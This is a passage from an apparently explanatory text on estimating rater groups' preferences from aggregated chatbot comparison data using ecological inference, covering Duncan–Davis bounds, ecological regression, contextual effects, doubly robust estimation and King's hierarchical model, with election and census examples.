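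Another advantage of an ensemble is that each member has a consistent point of view. A developer can train a chatbot on each one and let users choose between them, or show several answers side by side. But the members need not correspond to real groups of raters. In the earlier example of an even split, an ensemble that copies the population of BAC and CAB raters is also perfectly calibrated for the population of ABC and CBA raters. If the raters actually hold ABC and CBA, a developer who finds that ensemble will offer users one chatbot that gives response B and one that gives response C, although no rater ranks B first and half rank C last.

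## Bounds on group preferences when each batch's composition is known

Hidden types may not match real groups of raters, but if an analyst knows what share of a batch's choices each group made, Duncan and Davis's method can bound each group's preferences without any assumptions about how raters behave. The bounds are usually much tighter for a majority than for a minority.

### The limits for one batch

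Rearranging the earlier formula for a batch's pooled share, y, gives

p₁ = (y − (1 − c) × p₂) / c

where c is group 1's share of the choices, and p₁ and p₂ are the fractions of each group's choices that favor response A.

The analyst doesn't know p₂, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 1 gives the lowest possible p₁, and setting it to 0 gives the highest. Since p₁ must also lie between 0 and 1,

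max(0, (y − (1 − c)) / c) ≤ p₁ ≤ min(1, y / c)

The same reasoning gives the limits for group 2:

max(0, (y − c) / (1 − c)) ≤ p₂ ≤ min(1, y / (1 − c))

For example, a batch might contain 1,000 choices, 800 from group 1 and 200 from group 2, with 900 favoring A. At most 200 of those 900 came from group 2, so at least 700 came from group 1, which therefore chose A between 87.5% and 100% of the time. Likewise, at most 800 came from group 1, so at least 100 came from group 2, which therefore chose A between 50% and 100% of the time.

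In a second batch with the same composition, only 500 choices favor A. Group 1 made between 300 and 500 of them, so its rate is between 37.5% and 62.5%. Group 2 made between 0 and 200 of them, so its rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

In the second batch, if group 1's rate is 62.5%, group 2's must be 0%, and if group 1's is 37.5%, group 2's must be 100%. The gap between the groups could therefore be as large as 62.5 points in either direction. It could also be zero, because both groups might have chosen A half the time. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monotone Ecological Inference* that totals can never rule out such agreement within an area. One batch that contains both groups therefore can't prove that they disagree.

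### Minorities and contested questions

The table shows the possible range for a group's rate of choosing A, depending on how many of the batch's choices the group made and how many of all the choices favored A.

| Group's share of the choices | Pooled share 50% | Pooled share 90% | Pooled share 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–100% | 0–100% | 80–100% |
| 20% | 0–100% | 50–100% | 95–100% |
| 50% | 0–100% | 80–100% | 98–100% |
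| 80% | 37.5–62.5% | 87.5–100% | 98.8–100% |
| 95% | 47.4–52.6% | 89.5–94.7% | 98.9–100% |

The totals don't limit the possible range of a group's preferences if each response received at least as many choices as the group made. For a 20% minority, this happens whenever the pooled share is between 20% and 80%. The method gives narrow bounds on a small minority's preferences only when almost everyone made the same choice. Developers are more likely to want a minority's views on contested questions, where the range is usually 0% to 100%.

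Duncan and Davis's own example had this problem. As Cho and Manski recount, it used 1940 figures for employed women in Chicago, of whom 6.7% were nonwhite and 8.2% worked in domestic service. Those totals limit the share of domestic workers to between 1.6% and 8.8% among white women, but allow anything from 0% to 100% among nonwhite women.

### Combining several batches

To find a group's range for a whole dataset, the analyst adds up the smallest possible number of times the group chose A in each batch, does the same for the largest, and divides both sums by the total number of choices the group made. Here are the two batches from before and a third in which group 2 made most of the choices:

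| Batch | Group 1's choices | Group 2's choices | All choices of A | Group 1's choices of A | Group 2's choices of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 900 | 700–800 | 100–200 |
| 2 | 800 | 200 | 500 | 300–500 | 0–200 |
| 3 | 100 | 900 | 300 | 0–100 | 200–300 |
| Total | 1,700 | 1,300 | 1,700 | 1,000–1,400 | 300–700 |

Over the whole dataset, group 1 chose A between 58.8% and 82.4% of the time, and group 2 between 23.1% and 53.8%. These bounds can't be narrowed without further assumptions, because one batch's totals don't restrict what happened in another.

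The third batch is especially informative about group 2, whose range would be 25% to 100% without it. In general, the method works best when batches come mostly from one group or are nearly unanimous. Elzayn and colleagues show that the range shrinks to a single value if every batch comes entirely from one group, or if everyone in each batch made the same choice.

Merging batches discards this information. With only the grand totals, group 1's range would be 23.5% to 100% and group 2's would be 0% to 100%. Merging can never narrow a range, so analysts should keep the smallest batches for which they have both totals and composition.

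In this example, the groups' ranges don't overlap, so group 1 must have chosen A more often overall. But the two groups may still have chosen A at the same rate within every batch. If both chose A 90% of the time in batch 1, 50% in batch 2 and 30% in batch 3, their overall rates would be 67.6% and 42.3%, because group 2 made most of its choices in the batch where A was least popular. If the batches contained different comparisons, the gap could come entirely from which comparisons each group judged, as in Simpson's paradox.

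### Why the bounds don't describe individuals

The formula also works for a single rater, treated as a group of one, but it rarely reveals anything. Suppose someone made 20 of the 1,000 choices in batch 2. Each response received 500 choices, so this rater could have chosen A every time or never. The range would narrow only if either response had received fewer than 20 choices.

Even an exact figure for the group would not determine each member's preferences, because an even split can arise when every member is undecided or when members firmly disagree. Members also influence the figure in proportion to how many choices they made, so one who made half of the choices would have as much influence as all the others combined.

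### Ratings and more than two groups

In 2002, Cross and Manski extended the bounds to any number of groups and to outcomes with more than two values, such as ratings. Cho and Manski explain that the general result matches Duncan and Davis's for one group and a choice between two options.

Suppose a batch has 100 ratings on a five-point scale, with 20 ratings at each point. If a group gave 80 of them, its average must lie between 2.5, if it gave the 80 lowest ratings, and 3.5, if it gave the 80 highest. A group that gave only 20 ratings could have any average from 1 to 5.

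Cross and Manski also studied what follows if a group's average stays the same across certain batches. Sometimes the totals show that this assumption is false. In batches 1 and 2, for example, group 1's possible rates are 87.5–100% and 37.5–62.5%, which don't overlap, so its rate can't have been the same in both. If the assumption is consistent with the totals, it can narrow the range of possible rates, sometimes to a single value.

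### Letting preferences vary with composition

A group's preferences may depend on how common it is in a batch, which is called a contextual effect. Jiang, King and colleagues (2019), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, assume that each group's average rate changes linearly with the batch's composition.

Each group's line has a starting level and a slope, which makes four unknowns for two groups. The analyst can use the batches to estimate the curve that relates pooled share to composition, but this curve determines only three quantities. That leaves one unknown, which we can take to be group 2's slope. The analyst can limit its possible values because group 2's line has to stay within the Duncan–Davis bounds at every composition.

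An example from Jiang and colleagues' 2018 preprint shows how much this can help. Suppose there are many equal-sized batches, with group 1's share spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and exactly 10% of the choices in every batch favor A. Without further assumptions, group 1's overall rate of choosing A lies between 1% and 19%. In batches with almost no one from group 1, group 2 chooses A 10% of the time. As group 1's share grows from 0% to 100%, group 2's rate can't fall by more than 10 points, because it would drop below zero. It also can't rise by more than 10 points, because group 1 would then need a negative rate in some batches to keep the pooled share at 10%. These limits narrow group 1's overall rate to between 6.7% and 13.3%.

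Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 8,430 datasets in which the true answer was known, from sources including US and Indian census data. In the 88% of datasets that met a rule for when to apply the method, it narrowed the Duncan–Davis range by about 44% on average, and the narrower range still contained the true answer about 99% of the time. For the other 12%, they used the original range.

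The test is good evidence that the method works on many kinds of social data, but none of the datasets contained chatbot comparisons. A linear effect may be less plausible for raters if composition changes abruptly, for example when a developer switches labeling companies. Such a problem is sometimes detectable. Jiang and colleagues explain in an appendix that if no value satisfies both the linear model and the Duncan–Davis bounds, either an assumption has probably failed or there are too few batches.

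### Assuming only a direction

Elzayn and colleagues propose a weaker kind of assumption. Their method, monotone ecological inference, requires the analyst to judge the direction of an effect, but not its size or shape. Two directions matter:

- Within a batch, which group tends to choose A more often?
- Within a group, do raters tend to choose A more often in batches where group 1 is more common?

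The method uses two simple estimates as limits. The neighborhood model assumes that both groups choose A at the same rate within each batch. In the three-batch example, this puts group 1's overall rate 25.3 points above group 2's. If group 1 tends to choose A more often than group 2 in the same batch, the true gap must be at least that large.

Ecological regression fits a straight line to the batches' compositions and pooled shares, and estimates a gap of 57.1 points. This estimate is right only if there is no contextual effect on average. If raters in both groups choose A more often where group 1 is more common, the estimate includes this effect as well as the difference between the groups, so the true gap must be smaller than 57.1 points.

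The totals alone put the gap between 5.0 and 59.3 points. With both assumptions, it lies between 25.3 and 57.1. The analyst only has to assume that the two directions are the same, without knowing in advance what they are. Elzayn and colleagues call this condition contextual reinforcement. Under this condition, the sign of either estimate shows which group has the higher overall rate.

Elzayn and colleagues applied the method to Covid-19 vaccination in 3,115 US counties, using vaccination rates at the end of 2021 and votes in the 2020 presidential election. They wanted to know how much vaccination rates differed between Republican voters and everyone else who voted:

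| Assumption | Republican rate minus the rate for other voters, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −77.4 to +52.8 |
| Republicans were no more likely to be vaccinated than other voters in the same county | −77.4 to −5.5 |
| Within each group, vaccination didn't rise with a county's Republican share | −47.9 to +52.8 |
| Contextual reinforcement | −47.9 to −5.5 |

In Elzayn and colleagues' 2025 preprint, contextual reinforcement narrowed the range by 67% and showed that Republicans had a lower vaccination rate (33–56%) than Democrats (61–81%).

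The result depends on whether the assumption is right. Elzayn and colleagues argue that people's neighbors and local policies influence vaccination, so a county with many vaccine-skeptical Republicans would probably have lower rates among Democrats too. They also linked health records to voter registrations for about 1.3 million people and found both effects in the expected direction. The linked sample may not represent the whole population, but they needed it only to find the direction of each effect.

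The argument is harder to make for chatbot raters, who often work alone and may never learn who else is in their batch. Batch composition could still correlate with preferences for other reasons. A labeling company with many raters from one country might give everyone instructions that reflect that country's norms, which would support contextual reinforcement. But a developer might also recruit more raters from a group for prompts on which that group's views differ from its usual ones, which could work for or against contextual reinforcement. A small sample of choices with group labels would let the developer check whether it holds, much as the linked records did for vaccination.

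### What a dataset needs to record

For each batch, the dataset must record how many choices favored a given response and how many choices each group made. If the batch contains different pairs of responses, the outcome being counted must be defined the same way for every pair, such as choosing the longer response. The bounds then apply to how often each group chose the longer response in those comparisons.

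Calculating bounds from each group's share of raters instead of its share of choices can give a false range. Suppose group 1 has 80% of the raters but makes only half of the choices, and the pooled share for A is 50%. Using the share of raters would put the rate at which group 1 chooses A between 37.5% and 62.5%, when the correct range is 0% to 100%.

The composition also has to describe the same choices as the totals. If a labeling company reports that group 1 made 80% of a month's choices, an analyst can use this figure with the month's totals. But the figure may be wrong for any single pair from that month, since raters from group 2 alone might have judged that pair.

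Breakdowns by separate traits aren't enough to study combinations of traits. If women made half of a batch's choices and people under 30 made half, women under 30 could have made anywhere from none to half of them. *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model* (Moon, 2025) extended the bounds to this situation and applied them to standardized exam results from Rhode Island school districts. The ranges for differences in pass rates were very wide, and assumptions about the direction of the differences narrowed them only slightly.

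### Sampling error and the width of the bounds

The counts and the Duncan–Davis limits are exact if the question is only how the groups chose in the recorded comparisons. Sampling error matters when the analyst wants to know how a wider population of similar raters would choose.

Suppose the composition is fixed at 80% group 1, and the pooled share for A is 50%. With 100 independent choices, two standard errors are about 10 percentage points. Allowing for this error widens group 1's range from 37.5–62.5% to 25–75%. With 10,000 choices, the range is about 36–64%. More data of the same kind would bring the range closer to 37.5–62.5% but would not narrow it further. Repeated choices by the same raters provide less information than independent ones, so the sampling error in a real dataset may be larger.

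In the vaccination study, the estimated range under contextual reinforcement was −47.9 to −5.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −51.8 to −5.1. Sampling error added only about 4 points to the range's width of 42 points. Almost all of the uncertainty came from not knowing which people in each county were vaccinated.

In very small batches, the bounds can be exact. If a batch has four choices, three from group 1 and one from group 2, and all four favor A, the bounds correctly put both groups' rates at 100% for that batch. But a single choice by group 2 is very weak evidence of what the rest of group 2 prefers.

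## Estimating group preferences from differences between batches

Bounds are often wide because they allow for a group's preferences changing completely from one batch to the next. If an analyst assumes instead that these preferences stay the same on average, comparing batches can give a single estimate for each group. Ecological regression, which the statistician Leo Goodman proposed in 1953, uses this assumption. Its estimates are accurate when the assumption holds, but when it fails they can rank the groups in the wrong order, and the error may not be visible in the batch totals.

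### Fitting a line through the batches

The earlier formula for a batch's pooled share can be rearranged as

pooled share = p₂ + (p₁ − p₂) × c

where c is group 1's share of the choices, and p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two groups choose response A. If those rates are the same in every batch, this is the equation of a straight line. The analyst plots each batch's pooled share against c and fits a line. Its height at c = 0 estimates group 2's rate, its height at c = 1 estimates group 1's, and its slope is the gap between them.

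Suppose there are three batches of equal size, and group 1's share of the choices, c, is 20%, 50% and 80%. In every batch, group 1 chooses A 70% of the time and group 2 chooses it 40% of the time. The pooled shares choosing A are then 46%, 55% and 64%. The pooled share rises by 9 points for every 30-point increase in c, so the line reaches 40% at c = 0 and 70% at c = 1. These estimates match the two groups' true rates exactly, although no batch came from a single group.

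With enough batches, the method works even if a group's rate varies between batches, as long as the group's expected rate doesn't depend on a batch's composition or on how many choices it contains. Kuriwaki and McCartan state this condition formally.

Batch size matters because a simple regression gives a batch of 100 choices the same weight as a batch of 10,000. If group 1 likes A more in large batches, the regression will underestimate how often group 1 chose A overall. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that in 1959 Goodman suggested weighting batches by size, because totals from small batches are noisier. Weighting also removes the bias from batch size, as long as the size-weighted rates don't vary with composition.

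### When preferences vary with the mix of raters

Now suppose that group 2 chooses A more often in batches where group 1 is more common. Its rate is 40% plus one-fifth of group 1's share, which makes 44%, 50% and 56% in the three batches. Group 1's rate is still 70%. The pooled shares become 49.2%, 60.0% and 67.2%, and the fitted line gives these results:

| | Estimated rate | True rate over all three batches |
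|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| Group 2 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Gap | 30.0 points | 22.4 points |

Only group 2 breaks the assumption, but both estimates are wrong. Elzayn and colleagues give an exact formula for the error:

error in the gap = (covariance between choices and composition within groups) / (variance of composition across batches)

The covariance measures how strongly members of the same group tend to choose A more often where group 1 is more common. Here it averages 0.00456 over the two groups. Dividing that by the variance, 0.06, gives an error of 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points.

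Ansolabehere and Rivers (1995) explain in *Bias in Ecological Regression* that this error falls mostly on the smaller group. A line fitted with batches weighted by size must match the pooled share for the whole dataset, so overestimating one group's rate means underestimating the other's. In this example the two groups are the same size, so both estimates are off by the same amount, 3.8 points. If group 1 had made only 20% of the choices, its error would be four times as large as group 2's.

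The line misses the three pooled shares by 1.2 points at most, so few analysts would suspect a problem. Sometimes there is no misfit at all. Each of the following populations produces exactly the pooled shares from the first example, 46%, 55% and 64%:

| Population | Group 1's rates in the three batches | Group 2's rates | True overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates never change | 70%, 70%, 70% | 40%, 40%, 40% | 30.0 points |
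| The groups agree within every batch | 46%, 55%, 64% | 46%, 55%, 64% | 7.2 points |
| Group 2 likes A more in every batch | 22%, 40%, 58% | 52%, 70%, 88% | −15.6 points |

Ecological regression estimates a gap of 30 points for each population. In the last two populations, both groups' rates rise equally fast with c, which changes the slope of the line but keeps it straight. The regression's errors don't help either. *Ecological fallacy and covariates* (2015) points out that they are always uncorrelated with composition, whether or not the condition holds. A curved pattern does show that group rates vary with composition, but the estimated gap may still be right, because the effects in the two groups can cancel out.

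An impossible estimate is a clearer sign of error. Ansolabehere and Rivers applied ecological regression to Robinson's literacy data and got an illiteracy rate of −10% for immigrants, when the true rate was 10%. But the same method gave a plausible estimate of 27% for Black Americans, when the true rate was 16%, and the regression line accounted for 84% of the variation between states.

### Why the Wallace vote misleads

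The 1968 vote for George Wallace, described earlier, is a real case of a misleading slope. To estimate his support among Black voters, an analyst would extend the line through a state's counties to an imaginary county where everyone is Black. This ranks Black and white voters' support correctly in South Carolina but reverses the order in North Carolina, where the line slopes up.

White people in North Carolina's rural lowlands, where many residents were Black, were more likely to vote for Wallace than white people in the mountains, where few residents were Black. Wright (1977), in *Contextual Models of Electoral Behavior*, combined county figures with data on individuals and found that white support for Wallace across the South rose with the Black share of the local population. Differences in urbanization and education didn't explain the pattern, nor did living in Alabama, Wallace's home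 state.

White voters in North Carolina are therefore like group 2 in the second example, but their preferences varied so much with the local mix that the slope had the wrong sign.

### Comparing similar batches

One remedy is to compare only batches that are alike in other ways. Kuriwaki and McCartan call Goodman's original condition "coarsening completely at random," where coarsening means replacing individual choices with totals. A weaker condition, "coarsening at random," requires group rates to be unrelated to composition and size only among batches with the same covariates, which are recorded features of a batch such as the labeling company that supplied it.

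Suppose two companies each supply two batches of equal size. Company Y's instructions make raters in both groups 20 points more likely to choose A:

| Company | Group 1's share of choices | Group 1's rate | Group 2's rate | Pooled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 60% | 30% | 36% |
| X | 40% | 60% | 30% | 42% |
| Y | 60% | 80% | 50% | 68% |
| Y | 80% | 80% | 50% | 74% |

Fitting a single line to all four batches gives an estimated rate of 90% for group 1 and 20% for group 2, a gap of 70 points. Fitting a separate line for each company recovers the true rate for each group at each company. The analyst then averages each group's two rates, weighted by the share of its choices made at each company. Group 1 made 30% of its choices at company X and 70% at company Y, so its overall rate is 74%. Group 2's overall rate is 36%.

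The true overall gap is therefore 38 points. The groups differ by 30 points at the same company, and the other 8 points arise because group 1 did more of its work at company Y. A developer who wants to know how the groups' tastes differ should use the 30-point figure because, as in Simpson's paradox, the overall gap combines differences between the groups with differences between the companies.

Fitting separate lines becomes impractical when there are many covariates. But under coarsening at random, the expected pooled share is still a straight-line function of composition at any fixed covariate values. Kuriwaki and McCartan therefore recommend a regression that multiplies each covariate by each group's share of the batch, which lets a covariate affect one group's rate more than the other's.

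The analyst also needs batches with the same covariates to differ in composition. If every batch from company X were 20% group 1 and every batch from company Y were 80%, the analyst could not separate the effect of the company from the difference between the groups. The Wallace data have a similar problem. Kuriwaki and McCartan consider controlling for the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860. Among counties with similar histories, it is more plausible that white support for Wallace was unrelated to the number of Black voters. But that history predicts a county's racial mix in 1968 so well that little variation would remain, and the estimates would be very unstable.

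### The doubly robust estimator

An analyst who has the right covariates may still misjudge how they affect preferences. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (McCartan and Kuriwaki, 2026) presents an estimator that gives some protection against this mistake by combining two ways of estimating a group's rate.

The first is a flexible regression, which predicts what the pooled share would be if a batch came entirely from one group. The second is a set of weights for the batches. In the first three-batch example, suitable weights for group 1 are −0.5, 0.33 and 1.17:

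−0.5 × 46% + 0.33 × 55% + 1.17 × 64% ≈ 70%

The batch with the most choices from group 1 gets the largest weight. The batch dominated by group 2 gets a negative weight, which subtracts group 2's influence on the other two.

The estimator takes the average prediction from the regression and adds the weighted average of the regression's errors. If the regression is right, its errors average to zero whatever the weights are. If the regression is wrong but the weights are right, the added term corrects the mistake. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because only one of its two parts has to be right. But both parts depend on coarsening at random, so the estimator can't correct for an unrecorded cause.

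McCartan and Kuriwaki tested it on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 500 areas and three covariates:

| Method | Typical error, in points | How often the 95% interval contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Regression without covariates | 5.4 | 31% |
| Regression with covariates | 1.4 | 86% |
| Doubly robust estimator | 1.3 | 99% |

Almost all of the improvement in accuracy came from the covariates. The doubly robust estimator's main advantage was that it didn't understate the uncertainty in its estimates. The covariates had linear effects in these simulations, so the ordinary regression might do worse on real data.

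They also tried the estimator on public voter records from 1,759 Florida precincts around Miami. The records show each person's race and party. Regression without covariates overestimated Republican registration by 9 points among both white and Hispanic voters, and gave negative estimates for Black and Asian voters. With covariates such as income, age and past election results, the doubly robust estimates were within 2.5 points of the truth for white, Black and Hispanic voters. One important covariate was the share of Hispanic residents of Cuban origin. In neighborhoods where most Hispanic voters were of Cuban origin, 40% of Hispanic registrants were Republicans, compared with 24% elsewhere. Analysts knew to look for this difference because Cuban Americans' politics are well known, but developers may not know which differences matter within a group of raters.

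### How much an unrecorded cause could matter

Coarsening at random is generally impossible to verify from totals, so McCartan and Kuriwaki adapted a sensitivity analysis that asks how wrong the estimate could be if the analyst had left out an important covariate. The error is at most

ρ × S × C₁ × C₂

S comes from the data. C₁ measures how much of the unexplained variation in pooled shares the missing covariate would account for, and C₂ measures, roughly, how strongly it is related to composition. The last factor, ρ, is a correlation that an analyst can set to 1 for the worst case. A missing covariate does little harm if it is related only to preferences or only to composition.

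The robustness value summarizes in one number how strong the missing covariate would have to be to explain away a result. McCartan and Kuriwaki estimated that among Americans in households earning under $20,000, nonwhite people were exposed to 2 more micrograms of fine-particle pollution per cubic meter than white people. The robustness value was only about 3%, so a covariate that explained slightly more than 3% of the remaining variation on both counts could account for the whole difference.

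An analyst can judge whether such a covariate is likely by pretending that a recorded one is missing. A missing covariate as influential as education or population density probably wouldn't have reversed the pollution result, but one as influential as location easily could have.

Kuriwaki and McCartan ran the same analysis on the Wallace vote in eleven former Confederate states. Even after controlling for state, education, income and farm households, they estimated that support for Wallace was about 10 points lower among white voters than among everyone else, the reverse of the true pattern. But their sensitivity analysis showed that leaving out a covariate as important as state could shift the estimate by nearly 100 points.

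### Tests against known answers

Kuriwaki and McCartan also compared the methods on two datasets with known answers. The first came from North Carolina's voter file, which lists the race and party of 5.1 million registered voters. They reduced it to totals for 2,465 precincts and tried to recover the percentage of each racial group that had registered as Democrats. The doubly robust estimator's covariates were education, age, income, population density and distance to a major city or university.

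| | White | Black | Hispanic | Gap between Black and white voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 19.5% | 73.8% | 33.2% | 54.3 points |
| Ecological regression | 17.5% | 84.8% | 8.1% | 67.3 points |
| Doubly robust estimator | 17.6% | 84.2% | 28.7% | 66.6 points |
| King's model | 13.8% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 72.0 points |

Every method exaggerated the difference between Black and white voters, including King's, which assumes a particular distribution of group rates across precincts. This happened mainly because Black voters were more Democratic in precincts where more of their neighbors were Black, and those precincts most influence where the line ends up at 100%. The covariates barely helped with Black voters, perhaps because racial composition didn't vary much among precincts at similar distances from a city.

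The estimates for Hispanic voters show the danger of extending a line too far. Only 5% of registered voters were Hispanic, and no precinct was more than 27% Hispanic, so most of the line lay beyond the data. Ecological regression estimated that 8% of Hispanic voters were registered as Democrats, and King's model estimated 86%, but the true figure was 33%.

The second test concerned ticket splitting, or voting for one party's presidential candidate and another party's candidate for the House of Representatives. Kuriwaki and McCartan used anonymous records of individual ballots from 2020, covering parts of 63 congressional districts. The two groups were Biden voters and Trump voters, and the outcome was their House vote.

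In the records for one Wisconsin district, 16% of Biden voters chose the Republican House candidate. The regression estimated that 9% of Biden voters and 102% of Trump voters chose him. Across the 63 districts, the regression without covariates was off by an average of 3.4 points, usually because it underestimated ticket splitting. That error is large because only about 5% of voters split their tickets. Adding covariates improved the estimates modestly.

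The cause was similar to the one in North Carolina. Biden voters were least likely to split their tickets in precincts that were almost entirely for Biden, as were Trump voters in Trump precincts. Underestimating ticket splitting means overestimating how differently the two groups voted, so both tests erred in the same direction. Ansolabehere and Rivers had predicted this in 1995, when they showed that ecological regression exaggerates the gap when members of each group vote more alike where their group is concentrated, and when the groups differ most in areas that are nearly all one group.

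Chatbot data need not have the same bias. Neighbors often share incomes, churches and local news, but raters in the same batch may share only an employer. The error could be in either direction, depending on how the developer formed the batches.

### What the condition means for raters

McCartan and Kuriwaki also give a version of coarsening at random for individuals, which is easier to apply to raters. It requires that two raters from the same group who worked on different batches with the same covariates have the same expected chance of choosing A.

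Labeling companies could break this condition by recruiting different kinds of people from the same group. If one company hires conservative college students and another hires conservative retirees, the two sets of conservatives may disagree about slang or tone. Companies may also train raters differently or pay them in ways that reward speed. These differences bias the estimate if they correlate with the mix of groups at each company, for example if the company that hires students also employs fewer conservatives.

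A group label can also mean different things in different countries. A self-described conservative in Sweden may want a different answer about health care than one in Texas. When the groups are countries and each batch comes from only one, a regression is unnecessary because each pooled share is already that country's rate. But if each country also has its own labeling company, the totals can't separate national preferences from the effects of the company's instructions.

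Differences between prompts are probably the most serious problem, because two batches may have no prompts in common. Suppose the outcome is how often raters choose the longer response. Programmers might prefer long answers to coding questions and short answers to everything else. If the developer sends coding questions to batches with many programmers, programmers' preference for length will seem to rise with their share of the batch. Correcting for this would require including the prompt's topic as a covariate and having batches on the same topic with different shares of programmers.

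A developer can prevent most of these problems when collecting the data. Kuriwaki and McCartan compare Goodman's condition to what a randomized experiment guarantees, but assigning all raters to batches at random would give every batch nearly the same composition. With two equally large groups and 100 batches of 1,000 independent choices, the standard error of the estimated gap between the groups would then be about 10 points. It would be about 0.4 points if the developer instead made half the batches 10% group 1 and the other half 90%.

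It is therefore better to set each batch's mix of groups in advance, then draw its raters at random from a single pool for each group. Every batch should use the same instructions and either the same comparisons or a random selection from the same set. Raters should also work separately, because random assignment would not stop them from influencing one another.

Anyone who can organize this could usually record each rater's group next to their choices, which would make the regression unnecessary. The design is useful mainly when a labeling company knows its raters' groups but will release only totals for privacy reasons.

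## Hierarchical models for groups and individual raters

Ecological regression can produce impossible estimates because it ignores the bounds on each batch. King's 1997 model combines those bounds with the pattern across batches. The model is hierarchical, meaning it treats the unknown rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution too. Analysts can use the same idea to estimate one rater's preferences, but they need data that links each rater's choices to learn how much raters differ.

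### One line for each batch

The batch formula can be rearranged to give group 2's rate in terms of group 1's:

p₂ = y / (1 − c) − (c / (1 − c)) × p₁

As before, y is the pooled share, c is group 1's share of the choices, and p₁ and p₂ are the groups' rates of choosing response A. On a graph of p₂ against p₁, each batch becomes a downward-sloping line, and its true pair of rates lies somewhere on that line. King calls it a tomography line because the problem is similar to CT scanning, which reconstructs the inside of an object from X-rays that each pass through it along a line.

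King, Rosen and Tanner (2004), in *Information in Ecological Inference*, work through a precinct where group 1 made up 88% of voting-age residents and 19% of all those residents voted. The turnout rates of groups 1 and 2, p₁ and p₂, must therefore lie on the line p₂ = 1.58 − 7.33 × p₁. Group 2's turnout could be anything from 0% to 100%, but group 1's must be between about 8% and 22%. These limits are the Duncan–Davis bounds. The line also gives group 2's turnout for each possible value of group 1's. For example, if group 1's turnout was 15%, group 2's was about 48%.

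### Choosing a point on the line

To choose among the points on a line, King assumes that the pairs of rates from all the batches follow a single two-dimensional bell curve, cut off at 0% and 100%. Five numbers describe the curve: an average and a spread for each group, and the correlation between the groups' rates.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the five numbers that make the observed pooled shares most likely.
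2. For each batch, keep only the part of the bell curve that lies above its line. This gives a probability for every possible pair of rates in that batch.
3. Average each group's estimated rates across batches, weighted by how many choices the group made in each.

Suppose group 1 typically chooses A 70% of the time and group 2 chooses it 40% of the time. A batch split equally between them should have a pooled share of 55%, but one such batch has 60%. From that batch's totals alone, group 1's rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. If both groups' rates usually vary by the same amount, the model splits the difference evenly and estimates 75% for group 1 and 45% for group 2. If group 1's rate has twice the standard deviation of group 2's, the estimates become 78% and 42%. (These figures assume that the two rates are uncorrelated and ignore the cutoffs at 0% and 100%.)

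Such batch-level estimates are the main thing King's model adds to regression. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that its overall estimates, like those from Goodman's regression, depend on group rates being unrelated to composition. Cho and Manski report that the two methods gave almost identical estimates in the vast majority of simulated cases. The bounds can still help a lot in some datasets. According to King and colleagues, if precincts are spread evenly over all combinations of composition and pooled share, the bounds average less than half the width of the full range from 0% to 100%.

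King's book includes two artificial examples designed to make the model fail. In the first, he generated rates for 75 precincts that satisfied every assumption, and the model fitted them well. He then kept the same pairs of rates but assigned the highest ones to the precincts with the most members of group 1, and the model missed most of the true pairs. King concluded that no method could distinguish the two situations without an outside reason to expect one or the other.

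In the second example, he left all the totals unchanged but moved the true rates far from the center of the cluster. The estimated group averages were still correct, but the region that should have contained 95% of the true pairs contained none of them. A developer could therefore estimate a group's average preference well and still be badly wrong about most batches.

### Later Bayesian versions

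In 1999, King, Rosen and Tanner published a version that models the number of people who make each choice instead of the percentage. Each group's rates come from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The analyst chooses prior distributions for the parameters of those curves before seeing the data.

Modeling the counts makes little difference in elections. The variance King calculates in *Geography, Statistics, and Ecological Inference* amounts to about 1.6 percentage points of random variation in a precinct of 1,000 people. But in a batch of 20 chatbot comparisons, it would be about 11 points, and a model that left it out would treat chance variation as differences between batches.

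Count models can also handle more than two groups or options. Kuriwaki and McCartan criticize a widely used one, by Rosen and coauthors, because its prior treats the groups' rates in a precinct as independent, whereas King's original model estimates their correlation. They also found it sensitive to how categories were grouped. In their North Carolina test, its estimate of Democratic registration among Black voters was off by more than 40 points when Libertarians, 0.6% of voters, had their own category. Merging them with a larger category brought the estimate close to those of the other methods. A 2009 model by Greiner and Quinn allows correlation between groups, but its software is no longer on the main public archive for R packages.

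### Can the model's checks expose its failures?

King's book offers diagnostics, which check for signs that an assumption is wrong. In *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1998), the statistician David Freedman and three coauthors tested King's model on data with known answers. They found that its estimates were far from the truth and similar to those of ecological regression, and that the diagnostics were unreliable. The neighborhood model, which assumes that both groups in a precinct behave alike, was more accurate.

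King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, replied that the reviewers had misunderstood his approach and their own analyses, and had refused to share their data. According to McCue (1999), in *The Statistical Foundations of the "EI" Method*, King then used simulated examples to argue that the reviewers had misapplied his diagnostics, and they answered that King had been the first to refuse to share data and gave evidence that they had applied the diagnostics correctly. In *Rejoinder to King*, Freedman and his coauthors accepted that the method works when its assumptions hold, but maintained that the diagnostics don't distinguish its successes from its failures.

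King's later defense was more modest. In 2000 he wrote, correctly, that analysts need outside information and that the assumptions have some consequences visible in totals, so diagnostics can rule out some models. For instance, the lines may seem to cross in two places instead of one, which suggests two clusters.

But Freedman and his coauthors had the stronger case on whether users can tell when the model has failed. As the previous section showed, populations with very different gaps between groups can produce identical batch totals, so no check that uses only totals can distinguish them. McCue adds that if the rates follow an ordinary bell curve, King's batch estimates contain no more information than the errors from a regression, so checks based on those estimates can't reveal more than the errors do.

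Another response is to report more uncertainty. In *Ignoramus, Ignorabimus? On Uncertainty in Ecological Inference*, Elff and colleagues (2008) built intervals meant to account for the possibility that untestable assumptions are wrong. They tested the intervals on split-ticket voting in New Zealand's 1996 election, where the true figures were known, and the 95% intervals contained the true figure in 95.5% of districts.

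### Starting from individual answers

Multilevel regression with poststratification, often shortened to MRP, avoids the ecological problem because it starts from individual answers with each person's traits attached. Pollsters use it to estimate opinion in small areas from large national surveys. It has two stages:

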